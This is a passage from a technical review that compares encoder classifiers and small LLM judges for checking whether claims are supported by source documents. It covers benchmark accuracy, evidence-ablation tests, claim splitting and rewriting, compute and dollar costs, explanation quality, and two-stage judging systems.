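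Si and colleagues tested encoders and small LLM judges together on HoVer:

| Judge | HoVer | Average over all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| FactCG | 73.1% | 78.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| ClearCheck | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| FaithLens | 82.9% | 86.4% |

FactCG, an encoder, did no better than AlignScore on HoVer, even though its training data includes claims made from HotpotQA, the question set HoVer is based on. FaithLens drew on the same training data and scored 9.8 points higher than FactCG on HoVer. Its average lead was 8.2 points, so FactCG's disadvantage was only slightly larger on multi-hop claims than overall.

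MiniCheck-7B, a small LLM judge without ClearCheck's multi-hop training, led FactCG by less than 2 points on HoVer. ClearCheck led it by 7.2 points there but by only 1.9 on average. A larger generative model therefore isn't enough for good performance on HoVer, and its training matters a great deal. Si and colleagues don't give a HoVer score for their verdict-only Llama model, which would have been the closest comparison with FactCG.

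### Does a language model's verdict depend on the evidence?

A language model may accept a claim that the document doesn't support because it knows from its general training that the claim is true. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The model labeled a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cited the sentences it used. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds after the original verdict.

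In one example, the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Without the sentence that supports it, the model should answer that there isn't enough information, but it gives the same verdict and cites another sentence.

The study's measure of immediate sensitivity is 1 − a₁/a₀, where a₀ is the share of claims that originally get the correct label and a₁ is the share that still get that label after the first deletion. If these shares were 80% and 20%, sensitivity would be 75%. Deng and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on claims from FEVER:

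| Version | Original accuracy | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning with evidence removed | 95.7% | 99.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less sensitive to missing evidence. Fine-tuning may not usually have this effect, though. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough info" claims, so the model had no examples of that label during ordinary fine-tuning and was unlikely to learn to use it. By contrast, judges such as ClearCheck and MiniCheck-7B are trained on many unsupported claims.

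The third version was trained on each claim twice, once with the full document and once without the evidence, where the correct answer was "not enough info". To avoid leaving other evidence in the reduced documents, the researchers used three language models to search for supporting sentences that FEVER's annotators hadn't marked. The sensitivity carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19, where it was between 92% and 96%. On the climate claims, however, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the model may answer "not enough info" too often.

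A model can also look insensitive to the deletion when it is right to keep its verdict, as when two sentences each support the claim and it cites only one. And because the test deletes all the cited sentences, it doesn't show whether a model would change its verdict if it lost just one of two facts that it needs to combine. Running Lei and colleagues' paired test on small LLM judges would show this more directly.

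### Splitting the claim into single facts

Some systems use a language model to split each claim into single facts, then accept the claim only if every fact passes. Studies have found both gains and losses, as Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. Two of the studies discussed earlier tested splitting on a wide range of judges. The table shows the change in average balanced accuracy in *MiniCheck* and in average macro-F1 in the test by Si and colleagues:

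| Judge | *MiniCheck*, change in points | Si and colleagues, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | −3.3 | – |
| SummaC-ZS | +1.2 | – |
| AlignScore | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | +0.1 | – |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | −1.4 | – |
| FactCG | – | +0.4 |
| MiniCheck-7B | – | +0.1 |
| ClearCheck | – | +0.1 |
| FaithLens | – | +0.2 |

Most changes are too small to matter, and splitting makes checking take two to four times as much computation because most claims contain two to four facts.

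Even the gains for AlignScore and SummaC-ZS in *MiniCheck* may have little to do with checking facts separately. Nearly all of each gain comes from AggreFact-CNN, the dataset with the longest claims. Splitting those claims into facts raised balanced accuracy to 65.6% for AlignScore and 62.4% for SummaC-ZS, but tuning the threshold without splitting raised it to 62.6% and 63.0%, respectively. Requiring several facts to pass makes a lenient judge stricter, much as a higher threshold does.

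Splitting can also add errors. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of single facts, whether or not the document supports them, and its errors are independent. A fully supported claim with three facts passes only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. If one of the three facts is unsupported, the judge rejects the claim about 92% of the time. Its balanced accuracy on these claims is about 82%, so splitting helps only if the judge scores lower on the unsplit claims.

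Splitting a claim into separate facts can also lose meaning. "The mayor resigned because of the audit" might become "The mayor resigned" and "There was an audit", and a document could support both facts without saying that the audit caused the resignation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting preserves truth. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to limit the problem by checking each fact a second time with the whole claim as context.

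### When splitting should help

Splitting is most useful when a claim contains several facts that a judge can check separately. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that judges often accepted unsplit claims on partial evidence. In the airline example, splitting would isolate the unsupported statement that experts disagree about weather, but the judge would still have to connect Trippler's reply with Lin's remark to see that it is unsupported. Splitting can't help with the claim about Harrison's age, which is already a single fact.

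How the system matches evidence to each fact also matters. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part and marked the evidence for it in news articles. Qwen3-14B, a model slightly above the usual size range for small judges, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false:

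| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 56.4% |
| Parts, each with all the evidence | 58.1% |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and its correct label | 58.7% |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | 54.9% |
| Parts, each with its own evidence and its correct label | 62.7% |
| Parts, each with its own evidence and a label predicted by Qwen | 59.6% |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and a label predicted by Qwen | 43.4% |

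Splitting helped most when each part came with its own evidence and a correct label. A real system wouldn't have those labels, which reveal much of the answer, so 62.7% is closer to an upper limit than a realistic score. With predicted labels, matching the evidence to each part made a 16-point difference. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, supplying the parts with all the evidence and no labels lowered macro-F1 from 75.5% to 68.8%.

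The task was to judge truth rather than grounding, but the results may help explain why splitting had so little effect in the two broader tests. Those tests usually checked each fact against the same document as the whole claim, so splitting didn't give the judge more relevant evidence.

Splitting should therefore help more when the evidence for different facts is in different documents or chunks. A judge that takes the highest score over chunks accepts a claim only if one chunk seems to support all of it. Suppose one chunk names the builder of a bridge and another gives its opening date. Neither supports a claim that states both facts, but each can support one of them. Splitting also lets a system search for each fact separately. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence, even if it isn't needed for judging whether the evidence supports the claim.

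How finely claims should be split may also depend on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found a strong correlation between judges' confidence and their accuracy across different levels of splitting. It proposes using confidence to choose the level, which doesn't require labelled examples.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

A sentence such as "He was 25 years old" depends on the sentences before it. Some systems therefore have a language model replace "he" with a name and add other missing context before the check. *MiniCheck* tested this on seven datasets, using GPT-4 to rewrite the claims. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but no judge's average score improved. The average stayed the same for AlignScore and GPT-4. The largest drop was 1.4 points, for MiniCheck-DBTA, which lost 6.1 points on WiCE.

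*MiniCheck* suggests that judges can often infer the missing context, particularly when the system has already found a document on the same subject. If a passage is entirely about George Harrison, it is usually clear who "he" is. Rewriting a claim may also make it unsupported by adding a detail that the document lacks, such as a person's first name.

Si and colleagues found that rewriting claims to make sense on their own changed results by 0.3 points or less for all ten judges they tested. Their test could hardly have shown a large benefit, because Seo and colleagues had already removed claims that don't make sense on their own from the collection it uses. Rewriting is still important when a system has to find the source document, because a search for "He was 25 years old" is unlikely to find a page about Harrison.

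## What do the judges cost to run, and what can they explain?

An 8-billion-parameter judge does about 18 times as much arithmetic as an encoder to give a one-word verdict on a short document, but either can cost less than ten cents per thousand checks. Writing out reasons takes much longer than processing the document. The reasons can help a user find an error, but they don't prove how the judge reached its verdict.

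### Counting the operations

A network uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A single pass therefore takes about two operations per parameter per token. For a check with 600 tokens of document, claim and instructions, this gives:

- 2 × 435 million × 600, or about 0.52 trillion operations, for an encoder the size of FactCG's
- 2 × 8 billion × 600, or 9.6 trillion operations, for a judge the size of FaithLens

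The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which matter more in long inputs. Abbes and colleagues report 1.1 trillion operations per check for RoBERTa-large and 16 trillion for Llama-3.1-8B, about 15 times as many. They mention savings of up to 1,000 times in their introduction, but the largest gap in their inference figures is about 52 times, between BERT-base and Llama-3.1-8B.

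Each token of reasoning takes the larger judge another 16 billion operations, so 200 tokens add 3.2 trillion, which increases the total by a third. Running time grows by a much larger proportion, because the model processes its whole input in parallel but writes one token at a time. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025), a study of repetitive reasoning, measured about 41 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 200 tokens take about 8 seconds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model took 32 milliseconds per token, so a smaller judge may not be much faster.

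A model spends much of its time on each token loading its weights from memory. Batching, which means processing many claims together, lets the system load the weights once for all of them. This lowers the cost per check but doesn't make any single check faster.

### Many claims about one document

Generative judges have an advantage over encoders when checking several claims against the same document. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each token's internal vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the document comes first in the prompt, its vectors are the same for every claim, so the system can store and reuse them. In an encoder, the document's vectors also depend on the claim, so the encoder has to process the document again for each claim.

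Suppose a response contains 20 claims of 50 tokens each, and the encoder splits the longer document into ten chunks of 500 tokens. The operations, in trillions, are:

| Document | Encoder | 8-billion-parameter judge, no reuse | 8-billion-parameter judge, with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 tokens | 10 | 192 | 25 |
| 5,000 tokens | 96 | 1,616 | 96 |

If the larger judge answers without writing out its reasoning, reuse shrinks the encoder's advantage from about 18 times to 2.4 times on the short document and eliminates it on the long one.

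Some encoder systems also process the document several times per claim. Oukelmoun and Semmar split it into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which means up to 31 passes for each claim. Each of the five splits covers the whole document, so the encoder processes roughly five times as many document tokens as in one pass. Even with an encoder as the judge, their system needs a language model of 7 to 9 billion parameters to split the response into claims, and they identify this kind of text generation as the step that needs the most compute.

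### Measured prices

The table converts published costs to a price per 1,000 checks. For the models they ran themselves, Si and colleagues assume that GPU time costs $0.80 per hour, as does *MiniCheck*. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) calculated the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* by multiplying token counts by list prices.

| Judge | Year of study | Reported cost | Per 1,000 checks |
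|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-DBTA (encoder) | 2024 | $0.20 for 13,000 | $0.015 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | $0.24 for 13,000 | $0.018 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed (11 billion parameters) | 2024 | $7.39 for 13,000 | $0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | $107 for 13,000 | $8.23 |
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 2025 | $0.1 for 1,200 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | $15.3 for 1,200 | $12.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 2026 | – | $8.93 |

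FaithLens costs about five times as much per check as the encoder, although because of rounding the true ratio could be anywhere from three to eight. The ratio is lower than the operation count suggests, even though FaithLens also writes out its reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test claims and probably different hardware and software.

At these rates, a million checks would cost about $15 with the encoder, $83 with FaithLens and $8,900 with GPT-6 Astra. The first two figures assume that the GPU is always busy. Renting one full-time at $0.80 an hour costs about $580 a month, so for a small service, idle time could affect the cost more than the choice between an encoder and a small LLM judge. The encoder does need less memory. Oukelmoun and Semmar's takes up less than 1 gigabyte, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at the usual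 16-bit precision.

A judge's cost depends on more than its size. SummaC-ZS has only 60 million parameters, but it cost $0.85 to run on the same 13,000 claims, four times as much as MiniCheck-DBTA, because its grid of sentence pairs requires many more passes through the model.

### Speed on the same GPU

*Grounding Probes* timed encoders and language models on one type of GPU, an Nvidia A100, using the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses:

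| Model | Parameters | Average time per response |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base | 150 million | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect, large | 396 million | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 billion | 60 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 198 ms |

The language models each made one pass and generated no text, which is enough to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Llama has 20 times as many parameters as the larger encoder but took only 1.5 times as long, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was faster than that encoder. This is probably because a small model handling one response at a time leaves much of a powerful GPU unused. When the average included many shorter texts, the larger encoder was faster, taking 37 milliseconds while the Qwen model took 49.

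Encoders can have a much bigger advantage when the aim is to process as much text as possible. In *Integration of Large Language Models and Traditional Deep Learning* (2025), a RoBERTa classifier processed 371 sentences of medical notes per second, about 73 times as many as the 5.1 processed by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to find social factors that affect health, not to check grounding. The speed difference is also well above the difference in how much arithmetic the two models do, so the way each model was run probably accounts for much of it.

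### What an encoder can point to

A plain encoder returns only a score, which *MiniCheck* lists as a limitation of its own models. Splitting a claim into single facts can show which fact failed, although it rarely improves accuracy. When an encoder judges a document in chunks, the system can also show the user the highest-scoring chunk. The verdict depends only on that chunk's score, but the user may still have to search several hundred words.

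For each claim, Oukelmoun and Semmar keep as evidence the chunk that supports it most and the chunk that contradicts it most. This helps a user tell whether the document contradicts a claim or never mentions it. They illustrate the method with a worked example but don't measure how often it finds the right evidence, because their test sets have no labels for individual claims.

Other encoders label each token and can highlight the unsupported part of an answer. Parchiev and colleagues tested this on the English part of PsiloQA, a dataset of answers with marked errors. They measured overlap as the number of characters marked by the judge and also in the dataset, divided by the number marked in either. If 20 characters are marked in the dataset, the judge marks 25, and 18 of these are the same, the overlap is 18/27, or 67%.

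| Judge | Overlap | F1 for characters |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 63.2% | 73.2% |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 63.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, untuned | 59.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning matters far more here than the type of model. The untuned Qwen model marked almost nothing, while the fine-tuned version leads ModernBERT by 5.8 points on overlap but only 1.4 on F1. The untuned model's results imply that about half of all characters are unsupported. If so, marking every character would give an F1 of about 68%, which makes the F1 scores less impressive.

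Highlighting can't express every error. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* gives an example in which police let a company continue operating, but the summary says they ordered it to stop. If the whole phrase about the order is highlighted, a reader might think that someone other than the police gave it, so the paper proposes describing each error in a sentence. This is hard even for large models. The best of the four tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B, had an F1 of only 67% at finding the individual errors. The models often counted omissions as errors, and they tended to accept details that were true but absent from the source.

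### How good are FaithLens's explanations?

Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate explanations from FaithLens and other models:

| Text rated | Readability | Helpfulness | Informativeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's explanations | 98.8 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
| FaithLens's explanations | 92.4 | 93.4 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o's explanations | 94.4 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| ClearCheck's reasoning | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 77.3 |
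| FaithLens's reasoning | 81.4 | 76.6 | 68.4 | 75.5 |

FaithLens writes its reasoning first and then a separate explanation, which scored about 15 points higher. ClearCheck writes only reasoning, so its low score may be due more to the kind of text being scored than to the quality of the judge.

People also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They judged FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%. They found FaithLens's more helpful in 43% and GPT-4o's in 13%, but GPT-4o's more readable in 23% and FaithLens's in 15%. The rest were ties.

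GPT-4.1 rated explanations only where the verdict was correct, so the ratings don't show whether an explanation would help a user spot a wrong verdict. That is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation. A fluent explanation could even make the user trust a wrong verdict more.

### InFi-Check's error types

Bai and colleagues trained their judges to quote the relevant evidence for each sentence, name the type of error, explain it and write a correction. The table illustrates the six error types with an invented source: "Holt & Sons built the Alder Bridge. It opened in 2011, before the Moss Tunnel, which opened in 2014." The last two columns show how often their Qwen3-8B judge and an untuned GPT-4o identified each type correctly.

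| Error type | Example of a claim with the error | InFi-Check (Qwen3-8B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Holt & Sons demolished the Alder Bridge. | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Entity | Holt & Sons built the Moss Tunnel. | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| Circumstance | The Alder Bridge opened in 2012. | 87.5% | 44.8% |
| Reference | The Moss Tunnel opened in 2014. Holt & Sons built it. | 100% | 50.0% |
| Link between events | The bridge opened after the tunnel. | 88.9% | 3.3% |
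| Outside information | The Alder Bridge cost $40 million. | 96.8% | 84.2% |

The trained judge averages 92.3% and GPT-4o averages 60.5% when error-free claims are counted as a seventh type. But the 519 test examples come from the same procedure as the training data, in which a language model inserts errors of a chosen type. The trained judge was therefore trained on the same error definitions and ways of making errors that the test uses.

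The trained Qwen judge's lead nearly disappears on FRANK, the set of news summaries mentioned earlier. Its balanced accuracy there was 77.2%, against 76.5% for GPT-5 and 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with one worked example. FRANK's error types overlap, so the score uses only two categories and doesn't test whether the judge names the right type. A developer can trust the labels more for sorting errors for review than for diagnosing them exactly.

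### Does the stated reason explain the verdict?

A model's written reasoning can influence its verdict without accurately describing the document. The swapped-reasoning test by Yaldiz and colleagues showed that a model's verdict can depend on its reasoning, but not that the reasoning depends on the evidence. *Beyond Correctness* examined three models trained to search for information and reason about it. Their answers were often right, but their reasoning didn't always use the retrieved evidence faithfully.

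Quoted evidence can mislead in the same way. Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model usually kept its verdict when the sentences it had cited were removed. In such cases, the verdict may not have depended on those sentences, even if they are relevant to the claim.

As the RefChecker experiments suggested, a model's internal vectors can contain information missing from its answer. Its explanation of a verdict may therefore leave out some of what it detected. *Grounding Probes* trained a simple classifier on the vectors of four language models and compared it with the answers the same models gave when asked directly. The classifier's AUROC was at least 16.6 points higher for every model. The comparison used a single untuned prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

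Users can still check an explanation against the document. If a judge writes that the album appeared in 1968, not 1970, a reader can look for the date, whether or not it determined the verdict. Quoted evidence is especially useful because software can check that the quotation appears in the source.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger judge

A two-stage system runs a small judge on every claim and a larger judge only on the uncertain ones. If the small judge uses *a* operations per claim, the larger one uses *b*, and a share *s* of claims goes to the larger judge, the average is *a* + *s* × *b* operations per claim. With the encoder and the 8-billion-parameter judge from the first calculation, sending 30% of claims to the larger judge takes an average of 0.52 + 0.3 × 9.6, or 3.4 trillion operations per claim, which is 65% less than using the larger judge every time.

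Do Rosario and Atef, who work at the company CustomGPT.ai, tested a two-stage system on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their cheap judge was Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities without writing text, and GPT-6 Astra handled the uncertain claims:

| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
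| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Both, in two stages | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The two-stage system cost about a third as much as Astra alone and had similar balanced accuracy, but it let more unsupported claims through. Choosing claims to send to Astra at random worked about as well as choosing them by Jev's confidence. Jev's scores separated supported from unsupported claims well (AUROC 86.8%). Its confidence, which the system uses to choose claims for Astra, was worse at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (72.2%). Jev alone was nearly as accurate as the two-stage system, so this test gives little reason to add the second stage unless it catches more of the errors that matter.

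Mixing scores from two judges can also make it harder to set a threshold. When *Grounding Probes* sent LettuceDetect's uncertain cases to the classifier on a language model's internal vectors, AUROC rose by 1.9 to 2.9 points, but the best achievable F1 fell by 2.6 to 4.2 points. The two sets of scores had different distributions, so no single threshold suited both. Averaging the two scores worked better, raising AUROC from 86.4% for the larger LettuceDetect model to 92.4% and F1 from 79.2% to 82.0%. But it requires running both models on every response, so it doesn't save money.

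Requiring an NLI classifier and a language model to agree can make results worse. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) combined Laurer's base DeBERTa classifier with untuned language models on 2,035 scientific claims. When the two disagreed, the system answered "not enough evidence". This lowered Qwen3 8B's macro-F1 from 79.4% to 73.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.0% to 67.3%.

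The classifier performed poorly, with a macro-F1 of only 31.6%, partly because of its set-up. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues ignored its neutral scores and rescaled entailment and contradiction to add up to 100%. They then accepted whichever label reached 52%, so the classifier could answer "not enough evidence" only when the two were almost equal, even though that was the correct answer for half of the claims. They had chosen the threshold on a sample with no such claims, so the tuning couldn't reveal the problem.
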